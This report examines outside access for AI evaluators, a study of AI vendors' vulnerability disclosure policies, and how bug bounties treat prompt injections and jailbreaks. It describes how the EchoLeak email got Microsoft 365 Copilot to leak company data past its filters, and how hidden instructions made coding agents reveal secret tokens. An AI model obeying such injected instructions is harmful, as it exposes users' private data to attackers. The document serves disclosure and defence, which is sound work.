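Hurel and colleagues treat weaponization, the use of the model to do real harm, as a possible result of the seven kinds of risk rather than a separate kind. They rate how severe each risk is for different types of access, from sending queries to working on the computers that run the model. They also propose technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. A developer can therefore use lighter controls for someone who only queries a finished model than for someone who can alter it.

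Hurel and colleagues find that a login with modest permissions, such as one that can only send queries, may still reveal where other models are or let an intruder move on to a system with wider permissions. The Mythos Preview case, which became public the month before the paper, fits this description closely. They also point out that stolen credentials and forgotten accounts aren't specific to AI, so companies already have well-tested remedies for both.

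Many of the examples Hurel and colleagues give come from outside evaluation, and they acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. The closest real case is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers the model, including its weights, and the full model then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure, which describes Meta's side of it, but someone had to upload the files, so a control against mistakes alone wouldn't have been enough. Once every approved researcher has a copy, the developer depends on all of them to be careful and honest.

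The proposal is for developers and evaluators to agree on common terms and levels of access, turn these into shared security standards, and revise the framework as new incidents and rules appear. This is reasonable, but it leaves each developer to make the hardest decision, which is how much access a good evaluation needs.

### How much an evaluator needs to see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. It also defines three access levels, which Hurel and colleagues adopted.

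| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | The model's answers and minimal information about it | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Partial access to the model's internal workings and substantial information | A model with much stronger capabilities than the last |
| AL3 (white-box) | Full access to the internal workings and comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

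The terms for levels of model access aren't standardized yet. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning as part of white-box access, while Hurel and colleagues list it at the grey-box level. A contract that grants "AL2 access" should therefore specify what the evaluator may do.

Outside evaluators usually have access near the bottom of the scale. Charnock and colleagues report that two of them, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, evaluators may miss a dangerous ability because they can't adapt their tests to the model, or overestimate an ability because they can't repeat a surprising result.

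Deeper access can make a test far more efficient. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only read the model's answers has about a 1% chance of seeing it in 100 attempts, and would need roughly 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance. An evaluator who can also see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word, can calculate the chance of that exact answer directly. Detecting rare answers matters because a popular chatbot may receive the same question millions of times.

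The log-probabilities that help evaluators can also help a thief, because they can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. An evaluator who studies the safeguards thoroughly learns how to get past them. Evaluators often want a version of the model that never refuses, because a refusal can hide what the model is able to do, but a criminal would want that version too. Longer evaluations help evaluators but keep their accounts open for longer, which gives an intruder more time to steal one.

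Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks. One method is structured access, in which the evaluator examines the model's internal workings through an API without receiving the weights. For example, the evaluator might ask how strongly a certain part of the model responds to a list of prompts, and the developer's computers would run the calculation and return the result. More ordinary safeguards from other industries include accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file an auditor opens, and rooms where auditors can read documents but not take them away.

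This reduces the conflict between thorough testing and security without removing it. Results can still leak details of the design, as log-probabilities do. The developer also runs the computers that produce the results, so the evaluator has to trust that the results come from the right model. Secure enclaves are protected computing environments that could let both sides keep their secrets, but they need to become more efficient and easier to run before companies can use them reliably at scale.

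Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits of wider access may outweigh its drawbacks, partly because companies already volunteer for outside tests that no law requires. This is weak support for AL3, because companies volunteer for the access they're comfortable with, which is mostly AL1. Their willingness to let someone query a model is little evidence that letting that person inspect it would be worthwhile. The better argument is that missing a danger could be very serious in a much more capable model but may do little harm in a minor update, so the more capable model justifies more access and more spending on security.

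Evaluators bear some of that cost. Small research groups may not be able to afford hardened sandboxes, live monitoring and staff to supervise escape tests. If developers demand these safeguards without helping to pay for them or hosting the tests themselves, only a few large organizations will be able to test the most capable models.

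## What 264 AI companies' disclosure policies say

Unlike outside evaluators, who have a contract with the AI company, people who happen to find a flaw usually have only the company's published rules to go by. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined what rules 264 AI companies publish and how the companies treat flaws in AI. The University of Edinburgh researchers presented the study at the USENIX Security conference in 2026 under a new title, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*.

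### How the researchers chose and read the policies

The researchers chose companies from Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories, including model providers, coding assistants and data science platforms. Gartner is a market research firm whose customers consult the lists when deciding what to buy. The researchers didn't rely on companies' own descriptions because many companies that advertise themselves as AI companies use little AI. They counted each company once, under its most central product, so a company that makes both models and a coding assistant counts as a model provider. The sample includes OpenAI, Google, Meta, Apple, DeepSeek and Huawei. The results may not hold for small firms that add someone else's model to a niche product.

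The researchers looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, in security.txt files, on the bug bounty platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, and through web searches. They collected 168 policy documents and found no way to report a flaw at the other 96 companies, two of which may have gone out of business. They may have missed a few contact addresses, but an outsider trying to report a flaw would probably miss them too.

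To compare documents of very different lengths, the researchers sorted the text into 15 elements, such as scope, rewards, safe harbor and response times. They then divided the passages about AI, which appeared in 48 policies, into 422 units that each expressed one idea, and labelled each unit by its content.

Labelling involves judgment, so two of the researchers independently labelled the same 100 units. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that luck alone would produce:

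kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the coders agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they agreed every time. The researchers' kappa was 0.816. If chance alone would have produced 20% agreement, for example, they agreed on about 85% of the units. This is a good result, but one researcher labelled the remaining 322 units alone. The score also covers only the labelling, so it is not evidence that the researchers found every policy.

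### How many companies accept reports

Piao and colleagues found that 40% of the 264 companies run a bug bounty, about 16% run an unpaid disclosure program, about 8% (21 companies) give a contact address without a formal process, and 36% have no reporting channel. About a quarter of the companies with no channel publish some information about their security, which may reassure customers but doesn't help someone who has found a flaw.

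The researchers compare the 64% of AI companies that have some channel for reporting vulnerabilities with the 72% of Fortune 100 companies that have a bug bounty. Only 40% of AI companies have a bug bounty, so the gap is much wider when both groups are measured the same way. Age and size probably explain much of that gap, since many AI companies are young and the Fortune 100 are some of the largest companies in the United States.

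Model providers did far better than average. Only 8% had no disclosure channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms. The researchers point out that many of these platforms are harder for an attacker to reach than a public chatbot. This is only partly reassuring, because a company may also expose its internal systems, as DeepSeek did.

Ten of the companies run private bounty programs, whose scope only invited researchers can see. Some of these programs may have detailed rules about AI that a study of public documents can't cover.

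### Policies that mention AI

Only 18% of the companies mention AI flaws or AI products in their disclosure policies. Among model providers, 48% do.

The policies that do mention AI are also more complete in other ways:

| What the policy contains | Policies that mention AI | Other policies |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor | 67% | 18% |
| A commitment on responding to reports | 65% | 31% |
| Rules of engagement for testers | 73% | 39% |
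| A list of systems in scope | 88% | 49% |
| A list of flaws that don't qualify | 79% | 41% |

Safe harbor is the difference that matters most to researchers, who may risk a lawsuit without it. About 32 of the 48 policies that mention AI offer it, compared with about 22 of the other 120. In total, only about a fifth of the 264 companies offer safe harbor in writing.

Companies with experienced security teams probably write fuller policies and were also quicker to consider AI. That is a more likely explanation than a paragraph about AI causing a company to improve the rest of its policy, which it probably doesn't. A quarter of model providers cover all 15 elements, compared with 6% of companies overall.

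Some of the elements are also less useful than the table suggests. A response commitment may be a fixed period, such as 90 days, or only a promise to reply as soon as possible. Among policies that don't mention AI but do require researchers to obey the law, three quarters name no particular law. An instruction to follow "all applicable laws" is little help to a researcher worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

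### Which AI flaws are in scope

The policies contain 140 statements that put a kind of AI flaw in or out of scope. The table gives the counts for eight kinds of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Data access (such as reaching another customer's data) | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization (acting without the right permission) | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
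| Data poisoning (planting harmful training data) | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements the model makes up) | 1 | 6 |

Companies readily accept reports of conventional security flaws, such as one customer being able to see another's data. They also accept reports of model extraction, which is specific to AI but threatens their own property. They are much less willing to accept reports about a model's outputs. Some exclude jailbreaks partly because they doubt anyone can prevent them completely.

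Whether a company accepts a report therefore depends partly on how the researcher describes the flaw. If a prompt injection makes an email agent leak a user's inbox, the report should start with the leak, because every policy that addresses data access accepts such reports, while four policies exclude prompt injection.

The counts are small, so the exact percentages mean little. Three of 11 statements about jailbreaking (27%) put it in scope, and if one more company had accepted jailbreaks instead of excluding them, the figure would be 36%. Piao and colleagues also give two different acceptance rates for hallucinations (14% and 17%) and for harmful output (42% and 45%). The counts in the table give 14% and 45%. The broad pattern is still clear, because no plausible correction would make hallucinations as widely accepted as data access.

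Each company also counts equally, however many people use its products. A researcher who wants to test a particular chatbot needs to read the policy of the company that makes it and can't learn much from the average.

### Proactive, silent and restrictive companies

Piao and colleagues classify 46 of the companies as proactive on AI flaws, 115 as silent and 103 as restrictive.

The proactive companies all address AI in their policies, but some welcome reports of AI flaws more than others. Nine are "active supporters", including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They explain which AI flaws qualify and why, and some publish testing guides or separate severity ratings. Microsoft, for example, has a table that rates the severity of common AI flaws. The travel company Skyscanner, also in this group, gives researchers a sample query for testing its AI for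 bias.

Another 29 proactive companies, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, add AI to their existing rules. They typically list AI products or types of attack with little explanation. The last eight, which included OpenAI and GitHub at the time of the study, direct AI problems to a separate form or email address and don't pay for reports of them.

The silent companies have a reporting channel but don't mention AI in their own policies. Of these, 49 use a bug bounty platform that lets researchers label a report as an AI flaw, but researchers don't know whether the company will accept such a report.

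A company whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still fix them. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has no rules about AI flaws in its policy, yet it has patched a weakness that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection. A company with an excellent policy may also ignore the reports it receives. The researchers studied documents and didn't send in test reports, so they can't show how often either happens.

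"Restrictive" is a misleading name for most of the third group, which includes the 96 companies with no reporting channel. Many of these may never have thought about the question. Only seven companies explicitly refuse reports about AI. One of them, the Brazilian bank Nubank, says its exclusion of products built on language models is temporary.

The 46 proactive companies and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53 companies that address AI, but the researchers elsewhere count 48. The difference is too small to affect the main finding that most AI companies give outsiders no guidance on AI flaws.

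### What companies pay for AI flaws

The researchers found 33 bug bounties that accept AI flaws and publish what they pay. Twenty use the same prices for AI flaws and ordinary ones. The other 13 price AI flaws separately: nine pay more for them than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four pay less. None pays more for an AI flaw than its maximum for an ordinary one.

This is mild evidence that the companies that pay for AI flaws take them seriously. But the 33 programs are only an eighth of the sample, and researchers don't always receive the advertised amount, as Hacktron's award from OpenAI showed.

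Some rewards also come from events that the public rules don't cover. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an invitation-only AI hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025 that paid out more than $400,000. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) puts Google's total rewards for AI-related flaws at over $430,000 by October 2025. If that total includes the Tokyo event, nearly all of it went to invited researchers.

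### How the policies changed from 2018 to August 2025

Piao and colleagues also compared old versions of each policy that mentions AI, mostly from the Internet Archive, and found 205 changes related to AI. More than half concerned scope or the kinds of flaw that qualify, which makes sense because a company has to decide which flaws it accepts before it can set a price.

The earliest change the researchers found was in December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor put its AI product out of scope. They report that the next came in 2020, when Asana, which makes project-management software, began accepting reports of prompt injection. The 2020 date looks doubtful, because they give the month as June in one passage and March in another, and both are more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, after which such attacks became widely known.

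Three companies made AI-related changes to their disclosure policies in 2021 and 2022, seven in 2023, at least 20 in 2024 and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025. Many companies were therefore still writing their first AI rules when the study ended, so its figures probably understate how many have them now. Microsoft changed its rules most often, mainly to adjust how it rates and pays for AI flaws.

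### Comparison with incidents and academic research

The researchers wanted to know whether companies accept reports about the problems that actually occur. They took 1,130 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and matched 320 of them to companies whose policies mention AI.

Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of the matched incidents, and misinformation for 15%. Yet only 5% of the companies in the sample accept reports about such problems. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft give a lot of attention in their policies to model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model misread them), but these made up less than 10% of incidents.

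This comparison is weaker than the rest of the study. The database relies heavily on news reports, and a chatbot that insults someone is more likely to make the news than a data leak that a company fixes quietly. The most common incidents also aren't necessarily the best suited to bug bounties. Bounties work well when a researcher can demonstrate a specific flaw and a developer can repair it, while a biased model may need retraining.

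The researchers accept some of this and don't ask companies to pay for every report of a harmful answer. They recommend that companies at least track such problems through a dedicated safety channel. That seems reasonable, because a company that turns these reports away may not notice that hundreds of people are describing the same problem.

Academic research resembled the policies more closely. The researchers classified 260 papers on attacks against AI, published at four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024, and found that most concerned technical attacks on models. The choice of conferences explains part of the resemblance, since researchers who study discrimination often publish elsewhere.

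Piao and colleagues conclude that companies' handling of AI flaws may lag behind both research and real incidents. Their clearest example is model extraction. Academics published the first such attack in 2016, but no company in the sample explicitly included model extraction in its disclosure policy until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Companies might have accepted reports of it under their general rules before then, so the delay in dealing with the problem may have been shorter than seven years.

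### What large companies have changed since

Several of the largest companies have rewritten their rules since August 2025, so parts of the study are already out of date.

OpenAI has moved furthest from its position in the study. In March, it launched a public Safety Bug Bounty that pays for prompt injections that reliably make a user's agent leak data or do something harmful (OpenAI, 2026). Ordinary jailbreaks remain out of scope, although the company sometimes runs private campaigns for particular dangers. OpenAI therefore no longer belongs with the companies that offer only an unpaid back channel. However, Quinn reported a maximum reward of $7,500, compared with $100,000 in OpenAI's bounty for ordinary security flaws.

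OpenAI added incentives for better reports when it raised its security rewards in November. According to Pogorelec, the company now multiplies the reward for a high-quality report, pays larger bonuses to regular contributors and sets aside money for people who test new features.

In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) closed its unpaid program to new reports and sent researchers to its paid bounty instead. The bounty's rules exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, but list an email address for reporting them. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules in good faith. Its safe harbor doesn't mention researchers' accounts, an omission it shares with CISA's sample wording.

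Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes a separate bounty for universal jailbreaks. Because another of its programs excludes jailbreaks, a single entry for "jailbreaking" can't describe Anthropic's position accurately.

Google launched a separate reward program for AI in October 2025. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that it combines the rewards for security flaws and abuse in one table, and that people should report harmful content through the product's feedback button instead. The button records details Google needs to diagnose the problem, such as the model version. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* adds that prompt injections and jailbreaks are outside the program's scope.

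Microsoft relies less on lists. Under its *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025), any critical vulnerability that directly affects its online services can earn a reward, even if the flaw is in another company's code. New services are in scope as soon as Microsoft releases them. OpenAI, by contrast, left the flaw in its forum software out of Hacktron's award. Microsoft's approach is better for researchers, who often can't tell in advance who wrote the code they are testing.

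Adobe, one of the companies that had simply added AI to their existing rules, now has a separate reward tier for AI flaws, worth up to $15,000.

Other changes respond to the number of reports people now produce with AI. In July 2026, GitHub split its bug bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). In October, Google temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its program for open-source software. Keverenge (2026) writes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google considered many of the automated submissions invalid and had warned in March about reports of bugs that didn't exist.

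On October 20, Microsoft began grading each vulnerability report as "Complete" or "Not Complete" (Microsoft, 2026). A report that lacks any required element, such as clear steps to reproduce the flaw, may earn its reporter less. This should save Microsoft's engineers time, but it could be hard on people who report AI flaws, because Microsoft requires a reliable demonstration, which is difficult to provide for a flaw that appears only on some runs.

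## When a prompt injection or jailbreak counts as a vulnerability

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team of the security firm Aim Security, told Microsoft that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's private data. Copilot is an AI assistant that answers employees' questions using their organization's emails and documents. Aim Labs called the weakness EchoLeak. Although it was a prompt injection, Microsoft handled it as a normal vulnerability, which rarely happens with jailbreaks, and gave it a severity score, a patch and the identifier CVE-2025-32711.

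### How one email could leak a company's data

The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When she later asks Copilot a question, it may retrieve that email and follow the instructions as if they were hers. Copilot then collects private data from elsewhere and puts it into a request to a web address the attacker controls, so it ends up in his logs. The attack is "zero-click" because she doesn't have to click on anything.

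Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that the attack got past defences Microsoft already had, including a classifier meant to catch injected instructions and a filter that removed links. Willison (2025) wrote in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that similar attacks had already turned up in a dozen products. He uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out.

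Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical, scoring it 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). NIST rated it high, at 7.5, in its US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In both records, the attacker needed no account and no action by the victim.

Microsoft finished the patch in May 2025 and Aim Labs published its findings on June 11, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim Labs had waited more than four months to publish, longer than Project Zero's 90 days. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It knew of no real attack using the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

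### What four companies accept

Google's AI reward program accepts attacks that leak data, copy a model's parameters or persistently tamper with a victim's AI environment, SecurityWeek reports. It excludes jailbreaks, but excludes prompt injections only when they affect content, so an injection like EchoLeak is in scope. The standard maximum was $20,000 at launch in October 2025, and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* puts the maximum for an outstanding report at $30,000. These figures may be out of date, because Google has since changed its bounty amounts, according to The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties*.

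Microsoft rates a prompt injection by what the attacker can do with it. Stealing another user's data, or acting with that user's permissions, is rated Critical if the attack requires no action from the victim and Important if the victim has to click. If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft calls it a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately under its responsible AI principles. Microsoft's severity table doesn't set bounty payments.

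Whether the victim has to click a link changes the severity rating. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot attack that also began with an email and searched the user's inbox, but ended with a link that the victim had to click. Under Microsoft's table, that attack would be Important and EchoLeak would be Critical.

OpenAI's security bounty (up to $100,000 before bonuses) covers access to data or features beyond a user's permissions. Its safety bounty (up to $7,500) covers text from a third party that hijacks a victim's agent, if the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI may move a report from one program to the other. The safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI may reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. OpenAI also runs a private program for universal jailbreaks that defeat its biological safeguards, and in 2026 it doubled the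 reward to $50,000.

Anthropic's public bounty covers flaws in its infrastructure and code, not jailbreaks. The old policy, for the unpaid program that the bounty replaced, also excluded "adversarial testing of our models". A researcher could have read that as ruling out prompt injection. The current rules are clearer because they exclude only issues with a model's content and responses.

Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for universal jailbreaks. Researchers have to apply, and those it accepts get a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model protected by Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for blocking dangerous requests and answers. The reward depends on how detailed and accurate their extracted answers are, so a jailbreak that works on only one question earns little.

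### Two findings under these rules

Suppose a researcher hides instructions in a document and shares it with another customer, whose AI agent reads it and sends the customer's private files to the researcher. A second researcher gets a chatbot to give an answer it should refuse, but only in his own session.

| Company | Injection that takes another customer's files | Jailbreak in the user's own session |
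|---|---|---|
| Google | Accepted as a data leak | Redirected to the product's feedback button |
| Microsoft | Accepted as Critical, or Important if the victim has to click | Redirected to a separate assessment of content |
| OpenAI | Accepted by the safety bounty if it works at least half the time | Refused by the safety bounty, unless it qualifies for a private program |
| Anthropic | Probably accepted, with a working demonstration | Redirected to an email address, or to the private program if it is universal and concerns biology |

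The entry for Anthropic is less certain because its public rules don't mention prompt injection by name. They forbid attacks on anyone else's account, so the first researcher should use two accounts of his own, one for each customer.

OpenAI's answer also depends on how the files leak. In this example, the document hijacks the victim's own agent, so the report belongs in the safety bounty. If the researcher's agent could read her files because OpenAI had failed to keep customers apart, the report would belong in the security bounty. The maximum reward there is 13 times as high, although the same files leak. OpenAI can move reports between the programs, which may reduce this problem, but researchers can't count on a transfer.

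The second researcher may be able to sell the jailbreak to Mozilla's 0DIN, which pays $500 to $1,000 for jailbreaks of other companies' models. Piao and colleagues found in their survey that the four companies' preference for injections over jailbreaks is typical.

### Whether only the damage matters

*Trust No AI* sorts prompt injections by which of three traditional security properties they break: confidentiality, integrity or availability. On this view, it doesn't matter whether an attacker got in through a model or through faulty code. EchoLeak broke confidentiality, so it was a vulnerability. The second researcher's jailbreak didn't expose anyone's data or interrupt anyone's service. It did change the model's behaviour, which arguably affects integrity, but only in a conversation he already controlled.

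This approach lets companies use the security teams and severity ratings they already have. It also prevents them from dismissing a serious leak just because a model was involved. An attacker who steals a login token through a prompt injection can do the same damage as one who uses a conventional bug, as The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* points out.

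Others argue that learned behaviour needs its own rules. Brown and Jaycox explain in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024) that it is harder for Google to define a valid bug because people give models instructions in ordinary language. In its 2024 rules on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, OpenAI described safety issues as "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, adds that existing report forms, severity scores and deadlines don't suit a jailbreak that affects every customer of a model's API.

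Much of this disagreement disappears if a company separates the decision to accept a report from how it handles the report. It can accept EchoLeak because of the damage the flaw could do, and still need special procedures to reproduce it and test the fix. However, judging reports only by security properties misses harm to people who never used the product. A chatbot that helps someone make a weapon may have leaked no data and done exactly what its user wanted.

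*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), written by Microsoft's testers, lists data theft and prompt injection under security, and illegal or harmful content under safety. A company that uses both categories can reject a jailbreak submitted as a security report and still take it seriously as a safety problem.

### The reasons for excluding jailbreaks

Google's program excluded jailbreaks partly because they usually affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to assess. This is a good reason to exclude a jailbreak that only makes a chatbot insult its user, but a poor one if the answer helps the user hurt other people or if the model can act outside the conversation. Jailbreaks are also easy to share, so thousands of other people may use the same one.

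Reproducing a jailbreak can also be difficult. Brown and Jaycox write that when a reported attack fails, Google's staff can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour happens only about once in 100 attempts. At that rate, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of showing it at least once, and staff would need about 300 for a 95% chance. Closely related models may also respond differently, so a clear video of the attack isn't always enough to reproduce it.

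But prompt injections have the same problem, and all four companies appear to accept those that steal data. OpenAI deals with it by requiring a 50% success rate. That requirement saves its staff time but is a rough measure of danger. An injection that works only 10% of the time wouldn't qualify, yet an attacker who sends ten such emails has about a 65% chance of at least one success. A better rule would also consider the damage and how easily an attacker can try again.

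Google's remaining reasons are that there may be infinitely many jailbreaks, which would make a complete fix impossible, and that it's hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. Neither problem is unique to jailbreaks. The Next Web cites a review of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable to prompt injection, and attackers who adapted to the defences succeeded more than 85% of the time. Companies also fix bugs in ordinary software one at a time, without expecting to find them all.

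Duplicates are a more practical problem because Google pays only the first person to report a bug. If two people use the same trick with different wording, the company has to decide whether to pay both. Anthropic's private program makes this easier by paying only for new techniques that work across a fixed set of questions. Judging whether a technique is new is still difficult, but there should be far fewer techniques than prompts.

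Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products in the program's first year. About one in six led to a repair or other protective measure, similar to the rate across its reward program as a whole. This suggests that reports about AI products can be worth reviewing, though the figures don't cover jailbreaks, which were out of scope.

Some companies reject a report because the behaviour is expected, which can be fair. For example, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has a mode that automatically accepts the model's edits to files, which other software on the machine may then run. Under Anthropic's bounty rules, the user who turned the mode on is responsible for this. If the product explains the risk, the user has chosen to accept it.

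According to TecnetOne, Microsoft also rejected four reports about Copilot from the engineer John Russell because they didn't meet its criteria for vulnerabilities. One involved exposing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), which Microsoft's severity table puts out of scope, so at least that rejection was predictable.

A case at GitHub shows how the same reason can be wrong. Security researcher Aonan Guan found that hidden instructions could make GitHub's Copilot Agent, which writes code, reveal secret login tokens. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, closed his report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. Guan then showed that the product's code contained a filter meant to keep such secrets away from the agent's commands. The filter was evidence that GitHub hadn't intended the leak, and GitHub reopened the report and paid him $500. ThreatCluster's *Comment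 And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's own post about the case.

### When the model itself is dangerous

How much a jailbreak matters depends on what the model can do. If a chatbot can provide only information that a search engine would also return, someone who defeats its safeguards gains little. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks of this kind. But if a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, its safeguards may be the main thing keeping him from getting that help. Defeating them is then serious, even if he does it alone in his own session.

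In May 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks, citing its models' growing capabilities as a reason to test its safeguards. It now pays up to $35,000. OpenAI's $50,000 reward for a universal biological jailbreak is almost seven times the most its safety bounty pays for hijacking a user's agent. Both companies evidently accept that some jailbreaks are more serious than many prompt injections, although they still exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary bounties.

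Not every developer had adopted this view. Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists no such bounty at DeepSeek and finds that Meta paid only for privacy or security issues, such as extracting training data.

The focus on biology also leaves out other dangerous abilities. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request the institute tested. According to *Policy Pulse*, experts needed six hours to develop it. An independent researcher with the same finding would not have qualified for OpenAI's biological program. The company occasionally runs private campaigns on other subjects, but a permanent program for cyberattacks would let such a researcher earn a reward at any time.

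The private programs also require more secrecy. Researchers who join Anthropic's must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they can't publish a jailbreak without permission even after Anthropic has fixed it. In its ordinary bounty, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. Brown and Jaycox describe Google's attitude as "we buy bugs, not silence".

Keeping a jailbreak secret is easy to defend while it still works, particularly if it could help someone make a weapon. Secrecy is harder to justify once the company has fixed the problem, because other researchers can't study the technique or check the fix. But the same jailbreak may still work on another company's model, so the best solution is probably to let the finder warn other developers before anyone publishes the details.

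### What it means to fix a model

The quickest repair is often a classifier that looks for malicious instructions or forbidden answers, because the company can add one without changing the main model. But a classifier also learns from examples and can miss an attack worded differently from them, as Microsoft's did with EchoLeak. A strict classifier may also block harmless requests, such as a security engineer's question about a phishing email she received.

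Removing some of the model's permissions is usually a more reliable defense against prompt injections. Under Willison's three conditions, the attack fails if the assistant can't read private data, never sees the attacker's text or can't send anything out. Amazon's business assistant, Amazon Q, had a flaw that could leak data through links. According to *Trust No AI*, Amazon responded by stopping the assistant from displaying links. This protects users however the attack is worded, but they also lose useful links.

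Guan had also found a prompt injection in Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks code for weaknesses. Anthropic blocked the command he had used to steal secret keys, but he pointed out that another command could do the same. He recommends giving an agent a short list of permitted tools, in line with the principle of least privilege, instead of trying to block every dangerous one.

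Permissions do little against a jailbreak that only produces text, because the company can't take away a chatbot's ability to answer questions. It can filter the answers or retrain the model to refuse more reliably. Retraining changes the behaviour itself, but takes longer and may affect unrelated answers. Brown and Jaycox also found that problems could disappear and return as Google changed a model's training, so a company should keep old attacks and rerun them on each new version.

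These repairs also need different tests. If Amazon Q can't display links, one careful check may be enough to show that this route is closed. A new classifier or a retrained model needs many more trials, and testers can report only that attacks succeed less often. A company that announces a "fix" should say which kind of repair it made.

Patching a product against one attack doesn't protect it from the next. Windows Central reported that after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, the security firm Varonis found SearchLeak, another chain of weaknesses that could leak data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. This doesn't show that the EchoLeak patch failed, but Copilot still combined private data with text from strangers, so researchers had good reason to keep looking for weaknesses.

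### Why many AI flaws have no CVE

A CVE record normally helps administrators check whether they are running a vulnerable version of a program and need to update it. EchoLeak's record is of little use for this, because customers couldn't choose a version of Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft had already repaired the service. The copy in the vulnerability database GCVE lists the affected version as "-".

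Version numbers would be hard to use even if Microsoft published them. A hosted assistant's behaviour depends on its weights, its standing instructions, its filters and the tools it can access, and the company may change any of these without telling customers. Two customers may also connect the same assistant to very different data, so the same flaw could be trivial for one and critical for the other.

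Still, a CVE gives everyone a common name and a permanent record. Microsoft issued another, CVE-2026-24301, for a different Copilot weakness that it fixed on its servers, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. A company can evidently issue identifiers for AI services despite the technical difficulties.

Customers may have to rely more on the company's own severity score. Since April 15, 2026, NIST has concentrated on vulnerabilities that attackers are already using and on those in federal or critical software. *Policy Pulse* reports that NIST no longer routinely gives the rest a separate score. A second score can matter, since EchoLeak's two scores were 1.8 points apart, but a vulnerability in a less widely used AI service might not get one.

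The strongest complaints about missing CVEs concern software that customers run in particular versions. Guan and his colleagues attacked Google's Gemini CLI Action as well as GitHub's and Anthropic's tools. All three run inside GitHub Actions, a service that starts programs automatically when someone changes or comments on a software project. The agents read text from outsiders while they have access to the project's secret keys, and instructions in that text could make them reveal the keys.

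| Tool | Reward | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | $100 | Rated it 9.4, blocked one command and added warnings to the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | $1,337 | Accepted the report |
| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | $500 | Closed the report, then reopened it and called the cause a known limitation of the design |

None of the companies issued a CVE or published an advisory, according to The Next Web. Maintainers of projects that still used an old version might therefore never learn of the danger, and automated scanners had no identifier to look for. Not every project was exposed, because GitHub's default settings withhold secrets when outsiders propose a change from their own copy of a project, but the owners of exposed projects needed a warning.

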